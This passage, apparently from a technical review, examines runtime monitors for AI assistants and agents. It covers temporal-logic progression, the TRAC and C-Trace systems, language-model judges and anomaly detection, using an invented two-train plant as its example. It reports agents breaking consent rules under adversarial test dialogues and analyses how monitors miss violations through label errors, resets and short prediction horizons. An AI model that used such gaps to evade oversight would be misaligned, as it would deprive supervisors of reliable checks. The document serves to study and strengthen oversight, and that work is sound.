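Those formulas count steps rather than clock time, but formulas with deadlines progress in much the same way. If the monitor processes one event per hour, `eventually[0,78h] p` becomes true when `p` holds now and otherwise becomes `eventually[0,77h] p`. When the interval shrinks to `[0,0h]`, `p` must hold immediately or the formula becomes false.

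Engineers more often compile the formula into an automaton before the monitor starts. An automaton is a set of states with a table that gives the next state and the verdict for each possible event. The ban on starting work on B while A is out needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". The monitor then does one look-up per event, and an engineer can inspect every state in advance.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because it keeps the rules separate and readable. The monitor can identify the broken rule, staff can add or withdraw a rule without recompiling anything, and an engineer can read the residual formula to see what is still required. Compiling a separate automaton for each rule could provide some of these benefits. Engineers could then add a rule without changing the other automata, but a supervisor would still learn little from the state numbers.

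Progression also has drawbacks. The residual formula can grow unless the program keeps simplifying it, and the method is incomplete, meaning it sometimes returns "undetermined" when the answer is already fixed. Suppose one rule requires a valve to always stay open and another requires staff to close it eventually for a test. No continuation can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start, but progression returns "undetermined" until somebody closes the valve. Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone, whom Alamdari and colleagues cite on this point, argue that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. A plant can reduce the risk further by checking for conflicting rules before it loads them.

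Memory can become a problem when one rule covers many things. A plant has far more than two trains, and the monitor must track a separate deadline for every component out of service. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, explains that online monitoring is fast and compact, but existing methods require the monitor to store every case that satisfies each part of a policy, and for some parts the number of cases is infinite. An audit of the finished log can handle those policies, but it uses brute force. This is a minor problem for the trains, because the list of components is long but finite.

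### Two proposals at hour 10

Suppose the invented plant has loaded the corrected 78-hour rule for train A, and the ban on starting work on B while A is out:

`always( A_found_out → eventually[0,78h]( A_restored or hot_standby ) )`

`always( begin_B → not A_out )`

Train A fails at hour 0, and staff notice at once. The reactor keeps running, and A is due back in service at hour 20. At hour 10 the assistant makes two separate proposals, one to isolate B at hour 12 and the other to move A's repair to hour 80.

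For each proposal, the monitor copies the two residual formulas, adds the events that would follow if the supervisor agreed, and continues rewriting. The table shows both copies next to the actual trace, in which the supervisor rejects both proposals.

| Hour | Actual trace | If staff isolate B at hour 12 | If staff repair A at hour 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A fails, 78 hours left | Same | Same |
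| 10 | Assistant makes both proposals, 68 hours left | Same | Same |
| 12 | B keeps running, 66 hours left | Work on B starts while A is out: violation | 66 hours left |
| 20 | A returns within its deadline | A returns, but the violation stands | 58 hours left |
| 78 | No deadline is running | No deadline is running | A is still out and the reactor is running: violation |

In the copy for B, `begin_B` and `A_out` are both true at hour 12, so the ban becomes false and stays false even though A returns eight hours later. In the copy for A's repair, the deadline shrinks hour by hour until only `eventually[0,0h]( A_restored or hot_standby )` is left at hour 78. Neither `A_restored` nor `hot_standby` is true then, so the formula becomes false. The monitor can reach both results at hour 10 because it doesn't have to wait for the events in a copy to happen.

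At hour 10 the actual trace breaks neither rule. Nobody has started work on B, and the plant has 68 hours left to restore A or shut down, so both verdicts are undetermined. When A returns to service at hour 20, that deadline no longer applies, and the first formula goes back to its original form so that it covers the next failure.

If the plant has also loaded its site rule against proposing work on B for a period when A is unavailable, the assistant breaks that rule at hour 10, because the proposal is itself an event in the actual trace.

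The results for the copies depend on the schedule. For instance, repairing A at hour 80 would comply if the plan also put the reactor in hot standby by hour 78. An alert should therefore include the assumption behind it, such as "A is due back at hour 20", so that a supervisor who knows it is wrong can correct it.

A plan with branches, such as "isolate B on Friday if the spare part is late", needs a copy for each branch. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate a written plan into a Kripke structure, a map of the possible states and the steps between them, and the plan's expected behaviour into temporal logic. A model checker then compares the two. On a simplified set of planning problems, GPT-5 achieved an F1 score of 96.3 per cent at telling valid plans from invalid ones. F1 combines precision, the share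 of reported cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the method reports. The model's formal notation was almost always free of syntax errors, but getting it to match the plan's meaning perfectly remains unsolved, so a mistranslated plan could pass the check and still break the rule.

### How TRAC works

Alamdari and colleagues built progression into a monitor called Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC). In an earlier workshop paper, *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith intended such methods for small and medium-sized businesses, many of which have little AI expertise. TRAC needs only the inputs and outputs of the language model it monitors, so it works with a model whose maker keeps the internals secret.

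At each step, a component called the labeller turns text and data into true-or-false statements and lists the true ones. TRAC then progresses the formula and reports a verdict. If the formula has changed, TRAC also saves the step number, the input, the output, the labels and the new formula. These records are the witness, the evidence for why the monitor reached its verdict.

At the invented plant, this witness would need some editing. The ban on starting work on B changes at hour 12, not when A fails at hour 0, so the witness contains the start of work on B and the label `A_out` but not the failure that made the label true. A supervisor would also want that record. For the 78-hour rule, the formula changes every hour if the clock is hourly, so the witness includes dozens of records in which only the time has changed. The monitor should leave those out.

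The basic algorithm finds only the first violation of a rule, because a formula that has become false stays false. A second version, TRAC with Reset, restores the original formula after each final verdict so that it can count repeated violations. The reset could mislead plant staff. If train A misses its deadline at hour 78, the monitor reports a violation and resets. Nobody discovers the failure a second time, so the new verdict stays undetermined even though train A is still out of service. A plant would need to keep the violation open until somebody restores the train or the reactor reaches hot standby.

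Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller never assigns a wrong statement or omits a relevant one. This means that when TRAC reports a violation, no later events can satisfy the formula, and when it reports satisfaction, no later events can violate it. The theorem applies only to the formula as written, so it does not rule out errors caused by a bad translation of the regulation, a missing log entry or a wrong label.

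### Language models as judges

A simpler design would give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC in three simulated environments, none of which is a real safety-critical operation. They tested agents that carry out actions themselves, not assistants that advise a person.

IPC-Trucks is a delivery problem from a planning competition, with one truck, 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. TextWorld is a text-based cooking game. One of its four rules has a deadline, allowing the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In ScienceWorld, agents do school science experiments. In the thermometer task used here, one of the five rules was to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

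The researchers told the agents the rules, recorded their actions, and had each method look for violations in the same logs. One judge received only the log and the rules in English. Another also received examples of compliance and violation for each rule, and a third received correct labels for every step as well. The fourth method, TRAC with Reset, used a language model as the labeller. Each method had 40 runs, and the researchers scored them by F1 against the results TRAC with Reset produced when given perfect labels.

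TRAC had the highest F1 scores. Even with a small model as the labeller, it outperformed the largest models working as judges, which cost far more to run. The judges often missed violations and flagged compliant actions. Giving them the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that their main difficulty was keeping track of the rules over time. The labellers were correct on 77 to 79 per cent of statements in IPC-Trucks, 87 to 99 per cent in TextWorld and 98 to 99 per cent in ScienceWorld, so the soundness theorem did not strictly apply to any of these runs.

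The scoring somewhat favoured TRAC because the answer key came from the same algorithm that TRAC uses. TRAC could lose points only through wrong labels, while a judge could also lose them by reading an English rule differently from the formula. For example, one rule might be that an agent should load package 1 at most once. Under the obvious formula, the second loading is a violation and triggers a reset, so the third loading counts as the first. A judge that flagged the third loading would be marked wrong, even though it would be right by any ordinary reading of the rule. Such cases may have been rare, but an independent human answer key would have shown whether they affected the scores.

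F1 is also a poor metric for a plant because it weights misses and false alarms equally. Operators would need the two error rates separately.

### Gaps, numbers of rules and distractions

To find out why the judges failed, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs that needed no interpretation. Each step named an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, for example a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer. The attributes were random, so a model could not predict the next step the way it might predict that a payment follows an invoice. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so a model that guessed would score about 50 per cent.

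The simple rule required event A and, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree with 16 alternative paths, each requiring a series of events in a set order. Every test setting used 40 samples across ten random seeds. The researchers did not test TRAC here because it makes no mistakes on these rules when the labels are correct.

In one test, the gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and fell to nearly chance level, while the most capable models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the smaller models ended up guessing, and the capable ones also got worse as the gap grew. The logs grew longer with the gaps, so the test cannot separate the effect of gap size from that of log length. At a plant, the two would increase together anyway. A log with one entry per minute has 4,680 entries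 after 78 hours, well beyond the longest gap in the test.

Another test increased the number of rules from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell as rules were added, and the drop was noticeable for smaller models on simple rules and for both smaller and capable models on complex rules. The number of rules may not explain the whole decline on complex rules, because the gap between events also varied, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty. Describing more objects at each step had a similar effect, with smaller models losing accuracy on the simple rule and capable models only on the complex rule.

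Clearer instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers wrote each of seven rules in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached. No version was reliably better across models and rules.

These results apply to models that work without tools. The models named in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle longer gaps. A model that could write and run a small program might do much better, but the program would then do the temporal reasoning. Alamdari and colleagues suggest model-written monitors as future work. For a plant, a fixed program that an engineer has already tested is safer, since checking the two-train rules takes only a few comparisons and a clock.

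### Predicting a violation

A verdict of "violated" on the actual trace arrives when the harm may already have begun. Predictive monitoring estimates the chance of a violation in the next few steps. Alamdari and colleagues do this by sampling. The monitor generates several possible continuations from the language model, progresses the rules over each one, and takes the share that contains a violation as the risk:

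`risk ≈ continuations with a violation / all sampled continuations`

In the experiments, the monitor looked three steps ahead and used one of three interventions if the risk exceeded a threshold. In resampling, the monitor generated five candidate outputs and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations. In prompting, it added the residual formula, translated into English, to the agent's instructions and told the agent to check its answer. In switching, it replaced the agent's output with one from the same model instructed to obey the rules and ignore the task.

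The researchers tested each method in 40 runs per environment, using an easier delivery problem with five packages and a paint-mixing task in ScienceWorld. For every model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate, and task performance did not fall significantly. This is encouraging, but "at least one of three" is a lenient standard. The best intervention varied, so an operator would have to test all three before choosing. The researchers also picked models that could do the tasks but still broke rules fairly often, which left plenty of room for improvement.

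Sampling is weakest for the rare violations that matter most in safety-critical work. If an assistant makes a dangerous proposal once in 100 times, a set of 20 samples will contain no such proposal about 82 per cent of the time. The experiments also used a more random setting for the samples than for the agents' real actions, so the estimated risk can differ from the true risk even with a very large sample.

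A horizon of three steps would also miss the proposal to repair train A at hour 80, because the violation is 68 hours away. The copied trace in the two-train example extends that far because it includes future events from the maintenance schedule. Using a copied trace also suits an assistant better. Sampling the model can predict an agent's next action, since the model chooses it, but what follows an assistant's proposal depends on the supervisor. The monitor does not need to predict the supervisor's decision, because it checks what would happen if the supervisor agreed.

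## How free text becomes events a monitor can check

The two-train rules use statements such as `A_out` and `begin_B`, and the monitor must determine at each step which of them are true. Conventional monitors do this using typed signals, whose names, units and ranges engineers fixed in advance. A position switch shows whether a valve is open or closed, and a flow meter measures litres per second, so the monitor can determine whether a statement is true with one comparison.

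An AI assistant writes in prose, so it can propose the same job in hundreds of ways, call a pump by a nickname, or mention an outage only to advise against it. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a single output may also contain only part of the information the monitor needs, so the labeller often has to read earlier messages, for example to identify what "it" refers to in "Do it on Thursday, then".

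### One sentence at the two-train plant

Suppose train A is under repair on Monday and the assistant writes, "A should be back by Wednesday evening, so I'd take the standby pump out on Thursday morning to replace the seal." The site rule for such a plan is `always( propose_B(start,end) → A_available(start,end) )`. To apply it, the labeller has to find the equipment, the action, and the start and end times, then look up train A's status. The table shows the result.

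| Item | In the sentence | In the plant's records | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | "the standby pump" | An open work order for a seal on B's pump | Train B |
| Action | "I'd take ... out" | No work has started | Proposal to isolate |
| Start | "Thursday morning" | The day shift starts at 07:00 | Between 07:00 and noon |
| End | Nothing | The work order allows six hours | 18:00 at the latest |
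| A's return | "should be back by Wednesday evening" | Scheduled for Wednesday at 20:00, not yet tested | Forecast |

The labeller can identify the pump from the work order. Looking up which pump was on standby on Monday would return nothing, because A was in pieces and B was running. If both pumps had an open order for a seal, the labeller should keep both candidates and ask which one was meant.

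The words "I'd" and "should" matter as much as the nouns because they mark a proposal and a forecast. If the labeller labels the proposal as work in progress, it adds `begin_B` to the trace and the monitor raises a false alarm on Monday. If it labels the forecast as fact, the monitor will treat A as available on Thursday even if the repair overruns. The labeller should therefore never take equipment status from the assistant's text when the plant has its own record.

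Some violations cannot be detected from the text alone. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew was following a controller's instruction to descend while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, whose orders take precedence, was telling them to climb. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) replayed the accident from the official investigation report. Its monitor flagged the descent 31 seconds before the collision, but only because it had the aircraft's motion and the avionics data as well as the radio calls.

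### When the plant's data are missing

TRAC's labeller, like many others, lists only the statements that are true, and the monitor treats all others as false. If the schedule has no return date for train A, the monitor treats `A_available` as false and raises an alarm, which is cautious but may be unfounded. If the log has no entry for A's failure, the monitor treats `A_out` as false and lets staff start work on B, which is dangerous.

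A safer labeller can output "unknown" as well as true or false. The monitor can sometimes reach a verdict even with an unknown label. If train A's status is unknown but B is definitely in service, the plant complies with the ban on having both out. If B is definitely out, compliance is unknown. An "undetermined so far" verdict on a deadline will resolve with time, but a label that is unknown because a return date is missing stays unknown until somebody finds the date. The alert should identify what is missing, for example "cannot check: no return date for train A".

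The supervisor also needs to know where each label came from. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that records this for agents that support decisions in defence staff work. It checks place, time and the meaning of text separately, then combines the results on a four-valued scale that records their origin. In the seal example, the six-hour estimate should carry the work order's number, because the assistant never gave an end time.

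An event can also be missing because it happened before the monitor started. Luvini and colleagues note that a missing clearance may mean that nobody gave one, or that the controller gave it before the recording began. Similarly, a plant monitor that restarts on Tuesday won't see the report of a component that failed on Monday, so it should load the current status of every component before it reads new events.

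### Keyword rules, classifiers, language models and forms

The simplest labeller uses keyword rules, which search for fixed patterns such as "train B" near "isolate". These rules are fast, give the same result every time, and are easy for an engineer to read. But this example would miss text that calls train B "the standby pump", and it would flag "do not isolate train B". Adding patterns only fixes the cases that somebody has thought of.

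A trained classifier learns from sentences people have labelled, so it can handle wording that nobody listed. The plant has to supply those sentences, and it will have few examples of the dangerous proposals that matter most.

A language model needs few or no examples and can link a reference to something mentioned earlier in a conversation, but its errors are harder to predict. In the TRAC experiments, language models labelled between 77 and 99 per cent of statements correctly, depending on the environment.

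The air traffic study is the closest test in safety-critical work, although the speakers were people using standard phrases rather than an AI assistant. When a controller tells flight AZA545 to descend to flight level 120, software transcribes the call and a language model converts it into an event that records the aircraft and the level. The monitor matches the call sign to an aircraft in the surveillance data. It then checks that the pilot repeats the instruction within 30 seconds and that the aircraft descends.

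The researchers annotated three busy hours at Allegheny County Airport in Pennsylvania without seeing the monitor's output, and found 12 violations, mainly in pilots' readbacks. On the same recordings and with the same rules, the monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.85 with the best language model, which corresponds to 11 violations found and three false alarms, to 0.36 with the worst, which corresponds to four found and six false alarms. The rule logic made no errors in 1,495 artificial situations with ready-made events, so the errors on real traffic probably came from transcription and labelling. Twelve violations are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, since one more miss would raise it by eight percentage points.

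Letting the best model reason before answering reduced its F1 score to 0.67 and raised the median time per call from 1.6 to 38 seconds. A smaller model took 0.3 seconds but found only eight of the violations. Luvini and colleagues suggest using the smaller model live and the better one on recordings. A plant rarely has to choose between them, because a proposal for work later in the week can wait the two seconds the better model needs.

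Their system discards any call that it cannot interpret or match to an aircraft. Losing an instruction can cause a miss, because the monitor has no record that the pilot had to respond. Losing the response can cause a false alarm. *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021) similarly treats a command as invalid if its call sign matches no aircraft on radar. That makes sense when the speech recogniser is the likely source of the error. But if an assistant refers to a pump that the plant doesn't have, the assistant itself may have made the mistake, and discarding the sentence would hide that from the supervisor. The labeller should keep the sentence in the trace and mark it as unresolved.

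The fourth option is to make the assistant fill in a form with fields for equipment, action, start, end and assumptions. Software can restrict a language model's output so that it always fits the form, as Luvini and colleagues do with their labeller. A form can also record severity. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), for example, labels each pilot readback with its correctness, error type and risk level. Restricting the output can guarantee that the equipment field contains an identifier from the plant's list, but not that the identifier is correct. If the form has no option for "unknown", the model has to enter a value even when the right one is unknown.

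The supervisor may also read something different from what the monitor checks. If the form gives Thursday at 08:00 but the accompanying prose adds "or tonight, if the crew is free", the monitor could approve Thursday while the supervisor agrees to tonight. The plant can prevent this by showing the supervisor the form, or text that a fixed template generates from it. Leaving prose out altogether would be a mistake, however, because an assistant's explanations contain claims and citations that no form has fields for.

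 A language-model labeller still has to read those.

### C-Trace: what wrong labels do to a monitor

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) measures how a monitor's results change as its labels get worse. The paper's system, C-Trace, monitors agents that handle personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These agents act on their own by calling software tools, such as one that looks up a customer.

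C-Trace records each user message, reply, tool call, tool result, consent and deletion request as an event. An extractor labels the kinds of personal data in the event, and a policy file links each tool to a purpose, such as support or marketing. Four rules then apply to the whole session:

- Consent: if a purpose requires consent, the person must have given it before the agent processes data for that purpose.
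- Purpose limitation: the agent may use data only for purposes that the policy declares.
- Data minimisation: a tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purpose needs.
- Erasure: after a person asks for deletion, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

In temporal logic, the consent and erasure rules look much like the plant's:

`always( process(purpose) → once consent(purpose) )`

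`always( erasure(person) → always( not disclose(person) ) )`

C-Trace checks each tool call before it runs and can block the call or remove excess data from it. It counts consent only if the application's own consent system recorded it, so a user's written claim to have agreed yesterday is not enough.

The researchers tested a shopping assistant, an airline service agent, a clinical records agent and a bank's onboarding agent, all running on GPT-4o mini. Each faced 400 dialogues, 100 per rule, in which a user tried to get the agent to break the rule. Half were machine-written variations on a few requests, and half opened with a prompt from published safety-testing collections. The researchers set up the agents not to refuse, so that the model's own refusals would not be counted as C-Trace's successes. Without a monitor, the shopping and banking agents broke the consent rule in every dialogue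 that targeted it.

#### Why the miss rate starts at zero

With exact extraction, meaning that the monitor works from the same labels as the answer key, C-Trace missed no violations. It also raised no false alarms in 400 harmless dialogues, half of which the researchers had designed to look suspicious. For consent, the set-up makes a missed violation impossible, because a violation in the answer key is a marketing call that went through without earlier consent, and C-Trace blocks every such call. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a check of the rule logic rather than a guarantee for real use.

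They then hid randomly chosen data labels from the monitor but kept all the labels in the answer key. The table gives the share of real violations that C-Trace missed, as a range across the four agents.

| Rule | 10% of labels dropped | 25% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
| Purpose limitation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Data minimisation | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
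| Erasure | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |

The zeros for purpose limitation are not evidence of robustness. That rule depends on the purpose label, which the researchers never dropped.

Most of the other miss rates are lower than the drop rate, probably because an event often carries several data labels and any one of them can be enough to trigger the rule. If an event has two such labels and each is independently dropped 10 per cent of the time, both are dropped only 1 per cent of the time. A plant might not have that redundancy. If `begin_B` is the only label that shows work has started, a labeller that drops it 10 per cent of the time will cause misses at the same rate.

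The researchers measured false alarms in a separate test by adding wrong labels to harmless dialogues. At a rate of 10 per cent, C-Trace raised false alarms in 0 to 16 per cent of dialogues, depending on the agent. At 25 per cent the range was 0 to 24, and at 50 per cent it was 0 to 54. A real labeller would omit some labels and invent others in the same session. Its errors would also follow patterns. For example, if it doesn't recognise "the standby pump", it will miss every proposal from an assistant that uses the phrase.

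#### Filters without a memory

Kahani and colleagues compared C-Trace with two filters that judge each event alone. One blocks any tool call that contains a type of data on a fixed list, such as health or payment details. The other, Microsoft's Presidio, is trained to recognise personal data. Both let through almost all the consent violations, because whether a marketing email is allowed depends on earlier events.

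The fixed list stopped every case of excessive data collection, but it also blocked 98 to 100 per cent of harmless dialogues at the bank, where customers have to identify themselves. Presidio raised false alarms in at most 2 per cent of harmless dialogues and caught much of the excessive collection, though 68 per cent of attempts still succeeded in one set of clinical dialogues. Better recognition reduced the false alarms but could not make up for the missing history. The comparison does not show that formal rules are better than a language model that reads the whole session, because none of the filters was such a model.

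Evaluating the rules alone in C-Trace added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, and no more than 3.6 microseconds for 95 per cent of events. The air traffic monitor's language model took between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds per call in its faster settings. If a plant uses a language model for labelling, that step will probably account for nearly all of the delay.

### From data protection to operational safety

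The form of these privacy rules carries over to safety-critical operations. A rule requiring consent before processing has the same structure as one requiring approval before isolation, and a ban on disclosure after a deletion request resembles a ban on using a part after an inspector has rejected it. The treatment of consent also carries over, so if the assistant writes that the shift lead has approved the job, the monitor should still look for the approval in the plant's approval system.

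A company can rely on its consent record to check whether a customer has consented, because the system exists to record consent. But a plant's maintenance log can list train A as available while its pump is seized. Even perfect labelling of text and records would not detect the fault, so a plant also needs sensor readings and test results. The C-Trace results also provide no evidence about the clocks and schedules that the two-train rules depend on, because none of the four data-protection rules has a deadline.

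Labelling was also easier for C-Trace, because a tool call already has a name and separate fields, and the policy file states its purpose. Advice to a person may have none of these. The miss rates in the table are therefore not estimates for a plant, but they rise with labelling errors, which is a good reason to measure those errors first.

Kahani and colleagues recommend that a monitor block an event when the labels for high-risk data are ambiguous. This default does little harm when the event is a marketing email, but a plant cannot adopt it for every recommendation. It might do great harm if the monitor withheld an assistant's advice to shut down a reactor because the labeller could not identify a pump.

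### Language models that judge compliance directly

Direct judges, which work without labels or formulas, were weak at tracking rules over time in the TRAC experiments. But they are easy to set up and can apply rules that nobody has formalised.

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges on 318 artificial customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. The researchers gave the simulated agent some altered rules, so they knew where it broke the real ones. For each of the agent's turns, the judge had to name the rule that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, detected 91 to 95 per cent of violations, depending on the domain, but judged every turn correctly in only 49 to 57 per cent of conversations. The figures for GPT-5 were 78 to 84 per cent and 28 to 47 per cent.

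The whole-conversation score is strict because the judge must get every turn right. The conversations averaged about 17 turns, and a judge that was right on 95 per cent of turns, with independent errors, would get only about 42 per cent of 17-turn conversations entirely right. The researchers also chose altered rules whose violations a language model had missed, so ordinary violations may be easier to find.

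GPT-5's most common error was applying the wrong rule, which accounted for 70 per cent of the missed violations that the researchers reviewed. It also flagged some compliant turns as violations. In one case, an earlier step had made the call the only available channel, and the agent promised to send a link to "this call channel". The judge flagged the promise because the rule mentioned the customer's selected channel. A judge at a plant could make the same mistake with "the standby pump" if an earlier step had established which pump that was.

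A much smaller model trained on 1,400 examples from the airline domain got more whole conversations right than GPT-5 in all three domains. A plant could run a model of that size on its own computers, but it would first need training examples with answers it trusts.

#### Agreement with experts

Yang and colleagues measured agreement with violations they had planted themselves, not with expert opinions. *EADC* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a legal expert on 36 responses. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82, so the judge mostly ranked the responses as the expert did. Correlation would not reveal whether the judge scored every response one point too high, but *EADC* also reports that the errors were small. A supervisor would still need to know how many violations the judge missed. With only one expert, the comparison also does not measure how often experts disagree with each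 other.

Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR and asked it to assess 251 violations that their answer key had identified. The model agreed with the key on 88 per cent of them. It agreed on all of the erasure cases and 99 per cent of the data-minimisation cases, but only 71 per cent of the consent cases. They attribute the lower consent figure to real ambiguity about when reusing a support channel requires consent. The answer key came from a program, so the comparison cannot show whether the program or the model was right.

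#### The GOVLLM panel

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes GOVLLM, a system that uses a panel of small language models to monitor compliance with European rules. Each model acts as a judge and answers four yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether the response acknowledges its limitations. If the judges' scores differ by more than a set amount, the system sends the case to a person to decide. Dussert argues that disagreement may mean the rule itself is unclear, and that averaging the scores would hide this.

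Dussert tested four models on 49 cases covering transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation and prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of a model). Agreement with the expected answers, averaged over three question orders, ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Dussert wrote the expected answers from regulatory sources, and independent experts have not yet checked them.

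Changing only the order of the four questions lowered the best judge's agreement on privacy from 77.5 to 52.5 per cent. Some judges wrote that a response failed to state its limits and then marked it as compliant. The worst judge usually gave reasons that matched its answers, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that the answer is right.

Averaging all four judges gave 61.8 per cent, lower than the best judge alone. Assigning each topic to the judge that had done best on it gave 72.6 per cent. But Dussert chose the assignments and scored them on the same 49 cases, which favours the panel, and the gain over the best single judge is only 3.5 points. The design also conflicts with using disagreement as a warning, because in normal use only one specialist judges each topic. A plant that wants that warning has to run at least two judges per question.

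The running cost need not be high. All four of Dussert's small models ran on one laptop, and Dussert cites earlier research in which a panel of smaller models cost a seventh as much as one large judge. Repetition is the larger expense, because a direct judge has to reread a growing log at each new event, while a formal monitor only updates its formula. Larger models may be less sensitive to question order than these were, but a plant would have to test that on its own rules.

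### Where a direct judge is the better choice

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that building and enforcing monitors must remain formal, with language models in a supporting role. This is right for deadlines, sequences and limits, because a formula checks them correctly whenever the labels are correct.

The argument is weaker for a rule that requires judgement. Suppose the plant requires an adequate risk assessment before anyone works on one pump while the other is running. A formal monitor can check the paperwork, but not whether the assessment covers the danger of isolating the wrong pump. A language model can read the document and detect that this danger is missing. Similarly, if an assistant presents a guess about a fault as an established diagnosis, a formula can't check for this until something else has judged the wording.

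Even a judge that is often wrong can help here if it can only flag cases for human review. It becomes dangerous if a favourable answer replaces a review that a person would otherwise have done. The plant should therefore use the judge to add reviews and keep the ones it already has.

The judge should answer one narrow question at a time, quote the passage it relies on, and be able to answer "cannot tell". The monitor can ask again with the questions in a different order and treat a changed answer as unknown. The judge should also be a different model from the assistant, since two copies of one model may share the same mistakes. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests assessments under the EU's AI Act against legal experts' annotations of sample cases. A plant could test its judge the same way against annotations by its own engineers, with at least two engineers per case to show where they disagree.

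A single rule can also use both methods. In `always( begin_B → once assessment_adequate )`, the formula checks the order of events, and the judge gives `assessment_adequate` a provisional label, which a qualified person confirms before work on train B begins.

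## Detecting anomalies when no written rule is broken

Much bad maintenance advice breaks no written rule. Suppose a pump vibrates because its foundation bolts are loose, but the assistant blames a worn bearing. Staff can follow every rule while replacing the bearing and return the pump to service with its bolts still loose. To catch such advice, a monitor can look for anomalies, meaning behaviour or inputs unlike what people expected or tested. An anomaly justifies only a closer look, because an unusual recommendation may be right. The monitor can also miss wrong advice that looks normal.

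### Four different problems

A rule violation, a wrong answer, an input outside the operating domain and a gradual change in behaviour are separate problems that require different evidence. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which developers designed and tested the assistant. The table gives an example of each at the invented plant, followed by a recommendation that is unusual but correct.

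| What the assistant does | Problem | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes starting work on train B while A is out | Rule violation | The rule and A's status |
| Blames a worn bearing when the bolts are loose | Wrong answer, though an ordinary one | An inspection of the pump |
| Advises on a new pump model whose manual it lacks | Input outside the operating domain; the advice may still be right | The list of tested equipment |
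| Advises postponing 20 per cent of repairs in March and 28 per cent in April | Gradual change, for better or worse | Weeks of records |
| Advises replacing the bearing in a pump that runs smoothly, because the manufacturer recalled that batch yesterday | None | The recall notice |

A monitor that flagged anything unusual would wrongly pass the bearing diagnosis, since worn bearings are a common cause of vibration, and wrongly flag the advice about the recall.

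Aviation researchers make similar distinctions for software that finds the runway in camera images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates inputs outside the operating domain, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs on which a particular model is not accurate enough. The last two differ because a model may be accurate on an unfamiliar image but fail on a familiar one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes another kind of failure, in which the image looks valid and the model reports high confidence, but the features it normally relies on are absent from its internal representation. A plant that buys an assistant usually cannot inspect the model's internals, so its monitor has to rely mainly on inputs and outputs.

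### Checking the input

The simplest detector compares the current situation with a written list of the conditions in which developers tested the assistant. An engineer might list 14 pump models, a reactor at power, and sensor readings between stated limits. At each request, the monitor looks up the current pump model, reactor state and sensor readings in the plant's records. If the pump is not one of the 14 models, or the record gives no model number, the monitor reports which condition failed.

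Range checks are easy to run and explain, but they depend on which conditions are listed. Two readings can each be within limits in a combination that nobody tested, such as a low flow with a high temperature. Dario and colleagues also point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions. Outside the tested domain, the test results no longer support relying on the assistant's advice, though the advice may still be safe.

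A monitor can detect anomalies in free text by comparing each new document with documents from past work. A language model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor stores the embeddings of the past documents, finds the few nearest to the new document's embedding, and flags the new document if they are too far away.

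Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested a distance check meant to keep irrelevant documents from reaching a language model that turned Japanese reports of harm from medicines and vaccines into English. They compared 80 reports with 25 other texts, mostly Japanese Wikipedia articles and fake case reports. The check had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.80 for telling held-out reports from the other texts. AUROC is the probability that the check ranks a randomly chosen irrelevant text as stranger than a randomly chosen real report, so guessing would score 0.5. The check ranked the real report as stranger in about a fifth of such pairs, which is a modest result when many of the irrelevant texts are encyclopedia articles.

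Embedding distance is a poor guide to small but dangerous differences. "Open the valve before starting the pump" and "close the valve before starting the pump" share nearly all their words and their subject, so their embeddings may be very close. A distance check is better suited to detecting off-topic requests, such as a question about a crane sent to a pump assistant.

### SafeLLM: an early attempt in offshore wind

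Offshore wind technicians work at height and near high voltage, often far from help. They also have to deal with many alarms, up to 500 in 24 hours at the Teesside wind farm in England. *SAFELLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) proposed an assistant that would read a sequence of alarms and recommend a repair. A monitor called SafeLLM would check each recommendation before a technician saw it.

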